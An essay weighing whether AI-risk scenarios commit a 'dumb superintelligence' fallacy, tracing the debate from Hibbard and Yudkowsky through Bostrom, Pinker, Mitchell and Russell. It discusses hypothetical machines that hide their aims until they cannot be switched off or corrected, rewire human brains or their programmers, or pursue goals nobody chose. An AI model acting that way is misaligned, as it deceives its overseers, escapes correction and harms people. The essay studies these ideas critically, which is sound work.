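# Is "dumb superintelligence" a real error in arguments about AI risk?

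## The charge and where it came from

Some arguments that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe depend on a machine that pursues the wrong goal with great skill. Critics have objected for about twenty years that these arguments contradict themselves, because the machine must be clever enough to overpower humanity yet fail to understand what people meant by the goal they gave it. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore named this the fallacy of dumb superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a system much better than the best humans in practically every field, including social skills, so a dumb one sounds like a contradiction in terms.

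In the usual example, engineers program an all-powerful computer to maximise human pleasure, and it puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical that popular accounts link with pleasure. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) takes the example from a 2012 *New Yorker* article by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who compared such a machine to a genie that gives people what they asked for and not what they truly desire. Loosemore first answered in 2012 that a machine so confused about the world "would never have become powerful in the first place".

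If he is right, a well-known family of arguments contradicts itself, and so fails without anyone having to examine an AI system. Defenders of the arguments reply that he has misdescribed the machine. They say it understands perfectly well what people meant but is not motivated by that understanding.

### Goals and proxies

Both sides talk about goals that go wrong. Suppose, for example, that a telephone company wants its support line to solve customers' problems. It can't measure that directly, so it measures how long calls last, on the theory that a solved problem usually makes for a short call. It then installs software that routes calls to keep the average length down. The software ends up sending difficult customers to a line that cuts them off, because that is the quickest way to lower the average.

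The software's goal, meaning the outcome it chooses its actions to bring about, is a low average call length. Call length is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the company wanted. The goal is misspecified, meaning that what the makers built in, by code or by training, differs from what they wanted.

The proxy was reasonable as long as the software could shorten calls only by solving problems. It failed when the software gained another way to shorten them. This failure doesn't depend on whether the software understood what the company wanted. That question hardly arises with a simple routing program, but it is the whole dispute when the system is a superintelligence.

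### The smiley faces

The dispute began with a proposal for making intelligent machines safe. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued that laws for robots of the kind Isaac Asimov imagined would not work, because laws are ambiguous and applying them takes judgement. He worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" and wanted to give machines emotions instead. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what they learned into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the machines had been doing and unhappiness discouraged it.

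Hibbard himself recognized part of the problem. He warned against reducing the machine's values to one number such as average human happiness, since the deaths of unhappy people would raise the average. The lawyer knows what the law is for, and the averaging machine calculates the average correctly, so neither misunderstands anybody.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), attacked the proposal on a mailing list in May 2003. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes his objection that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy a goal defined by human expressions of happiness. Yudkowsky added that the design would seem to work as long as the machine lacked the physical power to replace humans with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the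 fight. The machine in this earliest version of the story therefore conceals its intentions until it can win, which requires a fairly good understanding of how people would react. Hibbard began his answer with the nature of intelligence, which he took to be essentially a simulation model of the world.

By 2006 the example had changed from mannequins to smiley faces. Yudkowsky was circulating a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom was editing. The chapter used Hibbard's 2001 article as an example of technical failure, in which code faithfully does what the programmers wrote, but they wrote something other than what they thought. Yudkowsky imagined programmers training a neural network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones. The network might put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human. A superintelligence with that network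 hard-wired as its source of reward could then fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. In the published version, which Loosemore quotes, the failure stays hidden during development and appears only once the machine is more intelligent than its programmers and can make whatever the network classes as a smile.

In an email of 5 June, Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky had conflated Hibbard's idea with an unrelated US Army neural-network experiment and then explained how the experiment failed. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers could also build a system that recognized human expressions more accurately than any living person and was not fooled by tiny pictures. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) contains the charge itself: Yudkowsky's story assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but "so unintelligent that it cannot distinguish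 a tiny smiley face from a human face". Hibbard put this down to a preference for drama over reason.

These are two different replies, and the email is the better one. It makes an engineering claim, that the recogniser would be good enough. This may be true, and training on more examples would be a sensible way to achieve it. The accusation of contradiction is weaker because it treats the recogniser and the superintelligence as one thing, while Hibbard's own design separates them. Simple machines first learn to recognise happiness, and engineers later fix what those machines learned as the values of a cleverer machine. If the simple machines learned a slightly wrong boundary between happiness and other things, the cleverer machine would inherit the error in its values, however well it could otherwise tell a face from a drawing.

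Yudkowsky reprinted Hibbard's complaint in a later essay, *Magical Categories*, and returned to the case in a 2011 paper that Loosemore quotes at length. In that paper he gives two answers. The first is that a million training examples might still leave the boundary in the wrong place if none of them was a molecular smiley face, because the simplest rule that fits the examples is not guaranteed to exclude every object the machine could one day invent. The second is that even if the rule did exclude all such objects, the machine would fill the galaxy with as many real smiling human faces as the available matter could yield.

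The second part does more damage to the charge. In it the recogniser makes no mistakes at all. The trouble is that smiling faces were only ever a proxy for what Hibbard wanted, which was for people to be happy and prosper, and better eyesight does not repair a proxy. (Hibbard might fairly say that he had proposed voices, body language, health and wealth as well as faces. That makes for a richer proxy, and a harder one to satisfy cheaply.)

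### From a complaint to a named fallacy

People who were worried about AI noticed the same oddity. In a paper for a 2011 conference, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, called it the "singularity paradox". People fear that superintelligent machines will be too dumb to have common sense. He treated the paradox as a problem to solve, not as a reason to dismiss the fear, and reviewed other researchers' proposed solutions. So the observation that the machine in these stories is both brilliant and obtuse does not by itself favour either side. It became an objection through a further argument that no machine could be both.

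Loosemore supplied one in 2012, in an article for the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank. He reasoned that a machine that could not tell maximising human pleasure from putting everybody on a drip would also miss other equally basic things, such as that a million amps through its own circuits would destroy it, or which end of a weapon to point at the enemy. In his view, such a machine would not be a threat to anyone, and it could not become one, because the same confusion would have held it back at every stage of its development.

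The argument depends on inferring from one gap in the machine's knowledge that it has others. Loosemore assumes that a mind uses the same abilities to work out what "pleasure" means in an instruction as it does to handle electricity and weapons. That is plausible for people. The argument also assumes that the drip comes from a gap in the machine's knowledge, which defenders deny.

The 2014 paper also criticises a passage by Luke Muehlhauser, then of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In it, a superintelligence programmed to maximise human happiness finds it easier to rewire human brains, so that people are happiest sitting quietly in jars, than to build a utopia. Loosemore sees "a glaring inconsistency" in a machine that is too intelligent for anyone to stop, yet believes that benevolence might mean doing something violent to people against their will. He points out that most of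 us would question the sanity of a person who proposed the jars, and that it is strange to call the same proposal superintelligent when a machine makes it.

Loosemore also followed the smiley-face exchange one step further. Yudkowsky had said that critics such as Hibbard imagine a ghost in the machine, a sensible spirit that reads over the code and refuses to obey the silly parts. Loosemore answered that programmers could do without the ghost by writing checking code to compare what the machine is about to do with what they said they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this too and thought it an extremely good idea, but he warned that a machine with the goal of satisfying its programmers might do best by rewiring them. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to ask before it acts would not ask about the rewiring. In the longer version of the paper on the IEET website, he adds that the machine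 gets round its checking code only because Yudkowsky has ranked efficiency above it, and that reordering the directives would eliminate the whole scenario.

By this point the argument has shifted from what the machine understands to what it does. Checking code is a proposal for making a machine act on what people meant, and one can discuss it without assuming that the machine fails to understand them. Loosemore's other main argument in the paper also concerns what the machine does with its knowledge. He argues that a machine would be incoherent if it knew its own reasoning was fallible and still dismissed its makers' protests.

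Most readers have met the charge in the version that Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker gave in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). The excerpt in Popular Science, *We're told to fear robots*, includes it in full. Pinker describes a machine that floods a town because its goal was to maintain the water level behind a dam, and another that turns the universe into paper clips. Others, told to maximize human happiness, put people on dopamine drips, rewire their brains so that they are happiest in jars, or fill the galaxy with pictures of smiley faces. He calls these scenarios "self-refuting" for two reasons. They require humans gifted enough to design an omnipotent machine and "so moronic" that they give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require a machine that can transmute elements and rewire brains, yet is "so imbecilic that it would wreak havoc based on elementary blunders of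 misunderstanding". He says that a robot responds to "Grab the waiter" by hefting the maitre d' over its head only in a television comedy.

Pinker evidently liked the formula. He used it again in a newspaper essay that he adapted from the book, and Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, repeats it almost word for word in 2019, with "idiotic" for "moronic". The complaint about untested machines is a separate argument. It concerns the prudence of engineers, and it could be right or wrong whatever the machine understands. Only the complaint about the imbecilic machine is the charge of dumb superintelligence. (The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has pressed a related version, about common sense.)

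### The charge as an argument

None of these writers set the charge out in steps. It comes to three premises:

- **P1.** The catastrophe happens only because the machine misreads what people wanted.
- **P2.** A machine able to overpower humanity would understand what people want.
- **P3.** A machine built to serve people that understands what they want would act on it.

There are two ways to get from these to the conclusion that the feared catastrophe will not happen. The first combines P1 and P2. By P2, any machine powerful enough to cause the catastrophe understands what people want, and by P1, only a machine that misreads them causes it, so no machine will. Hibbard made this argument in 2006 and Loosemore made it in 2012. It targets a set of stories, and it can succeed against one text and fail against another, depending on what each author says goes wrong.

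The other way uses P2 and P3, without claiming anything about how the stories go. The powerful machine understands what people want, so it acts on what they want, and people do not want to spend eternity on a drip. (That last step is a safe assumption about humanity at large. It is less safe about whoever is giving the orders, but misuse is a different worry.) Its conclusion is about machines and is much more comforting.

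P2 appears in both, and the charge fails without it, because P1 and P3 together still allow for a powerful machine that misreads people and ruins them by mistake. The critic needs only one of the other two premises, and much of the debate has repeated itself because of this. A defender points out that the machine in the scenario knows exactly what its makers meant, which is a good reply to P1 if the texts support it. But the critic can grant this and ask why a machine that knows what its makers meant, and was built to serve them, would do something else. That question rests on P3, which the defender has not yet addressed. To defeat the charge, the defender has to refute either P2 or both P1 and P3.

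Conversely, a critic who proves P2, say by pointing to machines that interpret instructions very well, still needs P3. P2 is about understanding an intention, which means being able to state or predict accurately what a person meant or would approve of. Being moved by an intention means choosing differently because of what the person meant. Only P3 links understanding an intention to being moved by it.

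Pinker's position on P3 is awkward. He says that the ability to interpret a speaker's intentions in context is intelligence, which is a strong form of P2. He says the same of the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, which sounds like a reason for P3. But a few pages earlier he accuses people who fear a robot uprising of confusing intelligence with motivation, and insists that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". In *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks why vast intelligence could not serve goals that look insane to us, if intelligence can be wholly separated from motivation. Aaronson has no great stake in the matter, since he thinks other threats to civilisation are more pressing than AI.

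Pinker could reply that engineers would build the machine to care about what its users mean and would test whether it did. That is a respectable position, but it makes P3 a prediction about engineering. Such a prediction could fail without contradiction, so nobody who relies on this reply can call the scenarios self-refuting.

### What "understanding people" can mean

P2 and P3 both refer to a machine that understands what people want, a phrase that covers at least three abilities. Suppose a man tells his household robot to get rid of the mice.

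The robot may be able to predict that the man will leave crumbs on the counter, go to bed at eleven and shout if he sees a mouse on the stairs. A burglar who had watched the house for a month would know much of this too, without caring what the man meant by anything.

It may also understand what the instruction meant. The man was talking about the mice behind the cooker, not his daughter's pet mice, and he did not want the robot to get rid of the mice by burning the house down. Pinker's waiter example is about this ability.

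Or the robot may know what he would endorse on reflection. He has never thought about whether he would be content with poison, and he might not be if somebody told him how long a poisoned mouse takes to die. There may be no settled answer, because what he would say could depend on who told him and how.

Hibbard's smiley face belongs under none of these, because telling a drawing from a face is a matter of perception, and a machine could do it without knowing anything about what people want. The drip is mostly a failure to grasp an instruction, since nobody who says "maximise human pleasure" means that. The case becomes harder if the drip is replaced with a drug that makes people mildly more cheerful and slightly less curious, because it is then not obvious what humanity would endorse, or that people would agree.

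P2 is most secure for prediction, because a machine could hardly overpower humanity without foreseeing what people would do to stop it. A machine that predicts people very well can presumably also predict what the man would say if it asked whether he meant the pet mice, so prediction gets it much of the way to understanding instructions. Prediction helps less with reflective endorsement, where there may be no answer to predict. P3 is comforting only if the machine acts on what people meant or would endorse. A machine might instead understand people as the burglar does, and use that knowledge only to forecast their next move.

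## What the risk scenarios say the machine gets wrong

We can check P1, the premise that only a misreading leads to the catastrophe, by reading the risk scenarios. One test is to imagine that somebody makes the machine understand what its makers had in mind. If the machine would then stop, the scenario depends on a misreading, but if it would carry on, the problem is its goal. Some scenarios are described too loosely for this test to settle the matter.

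### A device with nothing to misread

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined an Outcome Pump, a device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If you connect it to a coin and choose heads, you will only ever see heads. In his scenario, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. You are in a wheelchair and can't go in after her, but you have the pump in your pocket.

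The user can also give each outcome a probability of triggering a reset, which makes outcomes that seldom trigger one more likely to be the final result. If an outcome *x* would ordinarily happen with probability *p(x)* and triggers a reset with probability *r(x)*, the chance of ending up with *x* is proportional to *p(x)* × (1 − *r(x)*). In Yudkowsky's example, a fair coin has a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails. The weights are 0.5 × 0.01 for heads and 0.5 × 0.99 for tails, so the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

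You can't give the pump instructions in English. Instead, you hold up a photograph of your mother, use pattern-matching software to pick out her body, and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air.

The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a rescue by firefighters is ordinarily a thousand times more likely than an explosion, but your settings give a million times more weight to the distance she travels in the explosion. The explosion is then a thousand times more likely than the rescue. No term in the calculation represents what you meant, so the pump can't misinterpret it.

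Patching the settings doesn't help much. If you rule out explosions, your mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The pump also has a regret button, and pressing it almost always triggers a reset. But the pump can still produce a future in which the user dies before pressing the button, and in the story a burning beam crushes him before he can reach it. Yudkowsky later found the same weakness in code that checks whether the programmers are satisfied.

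He goes on to list what else you wanted. You wanted your mother alive, unburned and not terrified, and you would accept the family dog's death but probably not a neighbour's. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He puts this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest complete description of something. That length is finite for human values, but he sees no reason to think it is small.

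In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay, complaining that people were citing it as proof that he had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He said the example's point is how much a superintelligence would have to *want*, not what it could predict, and that the example isn't about an AI. (Matthew Barnett makes a separate argument about what Yudkowsky and his colleagues did predict.) The original text supports Yudkowsky's account, so it doesn't rest only on what he said seventeen years later. He wrote in 2007 that the pump is not sentient, and that the only safe genie is one that "shares all your judgment criteria", which is a condition on what the genie values.

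So P1 is false of this story. The essay is less useful against a critic who relies on P2 and P3, because the behavior of a mindless device doesn't show how a machine with a mind would behave. Yudkowsky allows for a kind of genie to which one could safely say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", and the critic argues that a superintelligence would be that kind.

### Literal machines

The word "literal" has probably hurt the defenders' case more than any other. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) asked readers to imagine an unstoppably powerful genie that promises to return in fifty years. Readers must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If they have none ready, it adopts the first coherent moral theory that anyone states to it. Muehlhauser and Helm named it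 the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories follows orders to the letter, for example by polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper.

They expected bad results from every current moral theory because of two properties of the genie. *Superpower* means that it can reshape reality and so reaches its goals by efficient methods that nobody foresaw. *Literalness* means that it "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values" and so violates what feels like common sense to people. They said that a real machine with this much power would resemble the genie.

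"Recognizes" could mean two things here. The genie may be unable to take in anything vaguer than a precise specification, in which case the charge is fair. Or it may take in everything but act only on the precise specification. Muehlhauser and Helm wrote that common sense would not "mediate" the machine's pursuit of its goals, which suggests a point about motivation. But they also described common sense as a set of human psychological adaptations that an artificial mind might lack, which suggests a gap in ability. They added that the machine doesn't need "understanding" in the sense of John Searle, the philosopher who argued that a computer can manipulate symbols without grasping what they mean, and this won't reassure critics who already suspect them of imagining an unintelligent machine.

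Their examples are much clearer than their definitions. A genie given hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that only pleasure matters, fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible. A machine that aims to minimise human suffering kills everyone painlessly. A machine that aims to satisfy human desires rewires people so that they want nothing more than to lie quietly on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm gave two reasons why it would do this rather than build a utopia. One person's desires are often inconsistent, so no world could satisfy them all, and different people's desires conflict, but changing the desires removes both obstacles.

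Each of these machines reasons correctly from its theory. Philosophers use much the same results as objections to the theories. They say, for instance, that a consistent hedonist ought to plug himself into a machine that stimulates pleasure. The mistake was to give the genie a theory that people don't want anyone to enforce.

Loosemore's complaint about Literalness is again that the machine ignores its own fallibility. This would be a good objection to a machine that refused to check its reasoning. But knowing that its reasoning can fail gives a machine a reason to recheck whether its plan achieves the goal, and much less clearly a reason to adopt a different goal.

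The scenario of happy humans in jars, which Loosemore called inconsistent, closely resembles the one with people lying on the ground. In the passage he quotes, Muehlhauser says the machine "discovered implications of its decision criteria unanticipated by its designers". So the machine understands its goal better than its designers did. It would be inconsistent in Loosemore's sense only if it held a false *belief* about what benevolence is, and Muehlhauser doesn't attribute such a belief to it.

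Muehlhauser did invite this objection, though, by introducing the machine as one "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence towards humanity". If its designers had succeeded in that, the machine would not put anybody in a jar. Either they failed, or "benevolence" means only raising whatever the code counts as happiness. Muehlhauser's wording is careless, but the rest of the passage makes sense only on the second interpretation. On that interpretation, the machine makes no mistake and the scenario doesn't contradict itself.

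### A machine that knows and conceals it

Bostrom answered the charge in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases in which a machine achieves its programmers' goal in a way they would have hated. John Danaher, a legal academic, summarised the examples for the IEET. Programmers give the machine the goal of making people smile, expecting jokes, and it paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. They forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, and it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. They change the goal to "make us happy", and it puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains.

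Bostrom then imagines a reader objecting that a superintelligence must know that nobody meant this. He replies, "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." But its final goal is to make us happy, not to do what the programmers meant, so what they meant matters to it only as a means to that goal. It might find out what they meant in order to pretend to share their aims until it was too strong for them to switch off or correct.

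This is the burglar's kind of understanding, and the concealment depends on it, because a machine that didn't know what its programmers wanted could hardly put on a convincing show of wanting it. A misreading would spoil the plot. (Danaher thinks that supposing such concealment has "significant epistemic costs", presumably because good behaviour in a test would then prove very little. That is a complaint about evidence, and it does not suggest that the machine is confused.)

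Readers could see this point in 2014, four years before Pinker published his version of the charge. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book that year, summarised the chapter in *Superintelligence 12*. She asked whether a machine so smart would know what we meant, and answered "Yes, it knows".

One of Grace's readers suggested a better version, in which someone asks the machine for ten paperclips and adds that it must kill nobody, let the world go on as usual, and do nothing after making the paperclips. He argued that if the machine can't understand those conditions, there is no reason to think it can understand "make 10 paperclips" either. He knew that programmers would not state the goal in English, but he thought anyone able to specify the paperclips should be able to specify the rest.

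That argument is about what programmers can write, so it doesn't depend on the machine being stupid. Whether it works depends on how the machine gets its goals. If programmers have to write the goals in code, the paperclips are much easier to specify than "the world going on as usual". A paperclip is a small bent wire, while the world going on as usual covers nearly everything that anyone cares about. Programmers would also have to decide which changes count, since ten new paperclips are a change. If the machine takes requests in English and has the goal of carrying them out as the speaker meant them, both parts of the request may be equally easy.

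Bostrom had his own reason for worrying about modest requests, such as a request for a fixed number of paperclips. A machine that reasons well about probability never becomes completely certain that it has made them all. Another inspection would slightly reduce the chance that it has miscounted. If nothing in its goal counts against using up resources, it always has a reason to inspect again, and to build a larger computer to plan the inspections. The machine may know that a person would stop after counting twice, but its goal gives it no reason to do the same.

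A critic could place the misunderstanding earlier. Bostrom has in mind a seed AI, an early system that people program and that then improves itself into a far more capable one. He points out that computer languages have no built-in term for happiness, so the programmer would ultimately have to define it in terms of mathematical operations and the contents of memory. If the definition is bad, the critic might say that the system misunderstood happiness when it acquired its goal, even if it later comes to understand happiness very well.

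That is a reasonable way to use the word, but it doesn't make the charge correct. The story would contradict itself only if one machine were brilliant and obtuse at the same time. In Bostrom's story, the machine has the crude definition before it becomes brilliant, and it keeps its original goal throughout.

### Why critics hear a misreading

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the sentence that helps the critics most. In 2019 he asked readers to imagine a superintelligent climate control system whose job is to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level, and asked what would happen if it "believes the solution is to reduce the human population to zero." Mitchell quotes the question in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), compares it to science fiction about machines that misinterpret human desires, and says such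 a machine would lack humanlike common sense.

This is a natural reading of the sentence. If a town hired a man to get rid of its rats, and he believed the solution was to poison the reservoir, people would say he had not understood the job. A "solution" normally solves somebody's problem, and saying that someone "believes" something often suggests that it isn't true.

But the machine's belief may concern only the means to its goal. If that goal is a certain concentration of carbon dioxide, it isn't stupid to believe that removing people would help, because people cause emissions. The belief may be incomplete, since much of the carbon dioxide would stay in the air for centuries after the last person had gone. Russell's sentence about the climate machine is ambiguous on its own, but Mitchell also quotes his diagnosis, which is that we lose "if we insert the wrong objective into the machine"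 and it is more intelligent than we are. Read alongside that diagnosis, the sentence describes a misspecified goal. Mitchell also argues that general intelligence can't exist without common sense and social judgement. If she is right, nobody could build Russell's machine, but it doesn't follow that he was describing a confused one.

Comparing the machine to a genie causes similar trouble. Marcus, Yudkowsky, and Muehlhauser and Helm all wrote about genies. In folk tales, genies usually either twist the wish out of spite or take the words in a sense that no sane listener would. One of Grace's readers distinguished the spiteful genie from an agent that does exactly what its goal requires and disregards the harm to everything the goal leaves out. Only that agent resembles Bostrom's machine. King Midas, whom Grace also mentions, is a better comparison, because he got exactly what he asked for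 and the mistake was his own.

Even writers sympathetic to the risk arguments sometimes make the machine's error sound like a misunderstanding. Danaher explains that the machine "does not share" our conception of what making us happy involves, because nobody programmed that conception into it, and this sounds like ignorance. He then adds that the machine might well realise what our conception was and still not have the goal of following it, which is Bostrom's actual point. Muehlhauser and Helm quote a 1984 passage in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky warns that we may find out too late that "our goals have been misinterpreted", which describes a misreading as plainly as any sentence in these texts. Yet Minsky also says in that passage that our goals are ambiguous in themselves, so even a perfect interpreter would find no definite meaning in them. He ends with the fear that a slight accident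 of design could lead powerful machines to put their goals ahead of ours. A reader who remembered only Minsky's first warning could in good faith accuse the risk scenarios of relying on a machine that misunderstands us.

### Goals that nobody wrote down

In all of these stories, somebody chooses a goal and chooses badly. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dropped that assumption in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train current AI by gradient descent, which adjusts the system's internal numbers step by step until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing a goal into it. In the fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the resulting system may want things that nobody chose, in which case it has no specification to take literally.

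Their online supplement shows how far the dispute has moved. *Resources for Chapter 4* lists questions the chapter answers, including why an AI trained to be helpful would end up wanting the "wrong" things, and why further training would not fix this. *Resources for Chapter 5* adds the question of whether sufficiently intelligent AIs would discover that the right thing to do is to help everyone flourish. None of these questions depends on the AI misunderstanding what people want, and they are close to P3 phrased as a question.

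Yudkowsky has long used natural selection to explain the gap. Natural selection shaped human beings by favouring those who left surviving descendants. People have known this since the nineteenth century, yet many of them use contraception, because knowing what a process selected you for doesn't make you want it. The comparison shows that the gap is possible, but it is weaker evidence that the gap is likely in AI, because engineers, unlike natural selection, have intentions and can check the results partway through and change their methods.

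Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if powerful AIs "don't care about you at all" and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Nobody in this scenario has made a wish that the AI could misinterpret.

This fully answers P1, but it is harder to support than the older stories were. Anyone can see that a paralysed face might still be smiling, but showing that a system trained to be helpful will end up with a different goal takes evidence about how training works. The critic can reasonably ask to see that evidence.

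### The scenarios without the misunderstanding

Suppose each machine had a complete and accurate account of what everybody meant. If the Outcome Pump had a screen that displayed your wishes in full, the gas main would still explode, because the settings would be the same. The Golem Genie could read your diary and would still enforce the theory you gave it, because that is all it does. People would still end up in the jars, because that scores well on happiness as the code defines it. Bostrom's machine already has the information and uses it to deceive. The smiley faces would still appear in the version where the recogniser works perfectly. Rob Bensinger summed up this reply in 2013 as the genie knows but doesn't care.

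Hibbard, Loosemore and Pinker are right to object to other stories, in which an obedient machine is hopeless at understanding orders. If Pinker's robot is trying to obey, it will put the maitre d' down once it knows what "Grab the waiter" meant. The dopamine drip story fails in the same way if the computer is doing its best to follow an order, and so does the climate machine story if the machine's objective is to do the job as the people who assigned it intended.

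Whether the machine seems to blunder can depend on how the story is worded. In Muehlhauser's passage, programmers build a machine whose goal is to maximise happiness. If someone retells the story so that a person *tells* the machine to maximise happiness, the ending does look like a blunder, because the machine has received an order and got it wrong. The defenders' stories are consistent when the machine's goal makes no reference to what people meant, but this doesn't show whether anyone would build such a machine.

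| Scenario | What the machine knows | What it pursues | Does the charge apply, by way of P1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome Pump | Nothing, since it has no mind | Distance from the centre of the building | No |
| Golem Genie | Unclear from the definition of Literalness | The moral theory it received | To the wording, but not to the worked cases |
| Humans in jars | More about what its goal implies than its designers knew | Happiness as the code defines it | No, despite one careless sentence |
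| Perverse instantiation | Possibly everything the programmers meant | Smiles or happiness, by the most effective route | No |
| Climate machine | Unclear from the sentence alone | A preindustrial level of carbon dioxide | Only if "believes" refers to what people want |
| AI in the 2025 book | What people want, without caring about it | Things that nobody chose, left over from training | No |
| Obedient robot told to "Grab the waiter" | The words, but not what the speaker meant | Obeying the speaker | Yes |

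## Whether intelligence can come without common sense or human values

Some critics argue that nobody could build the machine in the defenders' stories, even if the stories are consistent, because intelligence comes with common sense and decent values.

That argument conflates two claims. The claim that general intelligence includes common-sense knowledge of people supports P2, while the claim that it also includes humanlike values supports P3. One can accept the first claim and reject the second, as Bostrom does.

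### Mitchell's case for a single package

Mitchell makes both claims in her 2019 article. She describes human intelligence as a strongly integrated system, whose emotions, desires and sense of self cannot easily be separated. She expects a generally intelligent machine to develop its objectives along with the rest of its intelligence, as it becomes part of human society and culture. Common sense, values and social judgement would then temper what it tried to do.

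Mitchell gives her evidence in a later paper, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which describes four fallacies that lead AI researchers to make overconfident predictions. The last is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. She counters it with embodied cognition, a research programme in psychology which holds that thinking depends on the body. Neuroscientists have found that the brain structures that control thought have many links to those that control the senses and movement. Linguists and psychologists have argued that many abstract concepts are based on physical ones, citing everyday metaphors such as rising prices and weak arguments. Mitchell adds that emotions and supposedly irrational biases may be part of what makes intelligence possible, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a "pure rationality" separable from them.

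All of this evidence shows that the parts are connected in people. They need not be connected in a machine that does the same job by other means, just as a loudspeaker needs no lungs to produce speech. In the paper, Mitchell says only that it is "not at all clear" that the attributes can be separated, and she lists the extent to which they can as an open question. In the article, she writes "I can't prove it" of her belief that general intelligence can't be isolated from human shortcomings. Her doubts are a good answer to anyone who simply assumes that the parts can be separated. But they don't show that the risk scenarios are self-contradictory, which would require proof that the parts can never be separated.

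Her claim about common sense is the stronger of the two. She describes common sense as a vast knowledge of the world and the ability to use it to recognise situations, predict what will happen next and act accordingly. A machine without that would be bad at overpowering anybody. But the philosopher Leonard Dung notes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that an AI might plausibly overpower humanity by outperforming people in some strategically important fields, without being a superintelligence. Such a machine could be superb at designing weapons but rather poor at working out what people mean. P2 is defensible if it is about superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, which includes social skills, but less so if it covers every machine that could do enough damage.

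Mitchell's claim about values needs more support, because human attributes don't guarantee good behaviour. Slave traders had emotions, selfhood and common sense. A machine that acquired these attributes in the same way people do would probably have values within the human range, but that range is wide. Mitchell also argues that nobody will be able to "insert" objectives into a generally intelligent machine. This is a problem for critics like Pinker, who rely on engineers to build machines that serve people, since a wish to serve people is also an objective. Mitchell seems to rely on something more like upbringing, which works for most children but not all.

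She also borrows an argument from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". People can't directly use their neurons to add up a grocery bill, and a thinking machine might likewise have no direct access to the fast circuits it runs on. This is a reason to doubt that a mind could combine human flexibility with a computer's speed and precision. But the machine could use a calculator, as people do.

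### Two uses of the word "intelligence"

Mitchell and Russell debated this on the Munk Debates podcast, where the motion was that the quest for "true AI" is one of the great existential risks of our time. According to an online commentary, *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Mitchell contended that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean by incomplete instructions. A machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out some simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, she argued, and it would be a mistake to call its intelligence superhuman. Russell replied that powerful systems could pursue beneficial or harmful goals, and that it is very difficult to put what we mean by "good" into a single objective fixed in advance.

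According to the commentary, Russell and Mitchell used the word "intelligence" differently. Russell meant the capacity to influence the future flexibly in the service of many different goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to being friendly or helpful. A corporation that pursues a rigid, short-sighted goal very effectively has a lot of intelligence in Russell's sense but little in Mitchell's, and the reverse is true of a dog that gets on well with its owner.

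Russell uses "intelligence" as AI researchers usually do. In 2007, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter drew on more than seventy existing definitions to write their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." This definition puts no condition on what the goals are, though some philosophers think it should. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, hold that a machine that fails to do what there is good reason to do "isn't really an intelligent machine", however sophisticated its methods and however well it satisfies human preferences.

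Choosing a definition of intelligence doesn't settle the dispute. If intelligence requires good ends, a machine that turns the world into paperclips is not intelligent, but Russell can call it powerful and worry about it just as much. Wright and Sparks don't claim that the definition removes the danger. They want researchers to design machines that reason about which ends are good, which would be pointless if every capable machine did so anyway.

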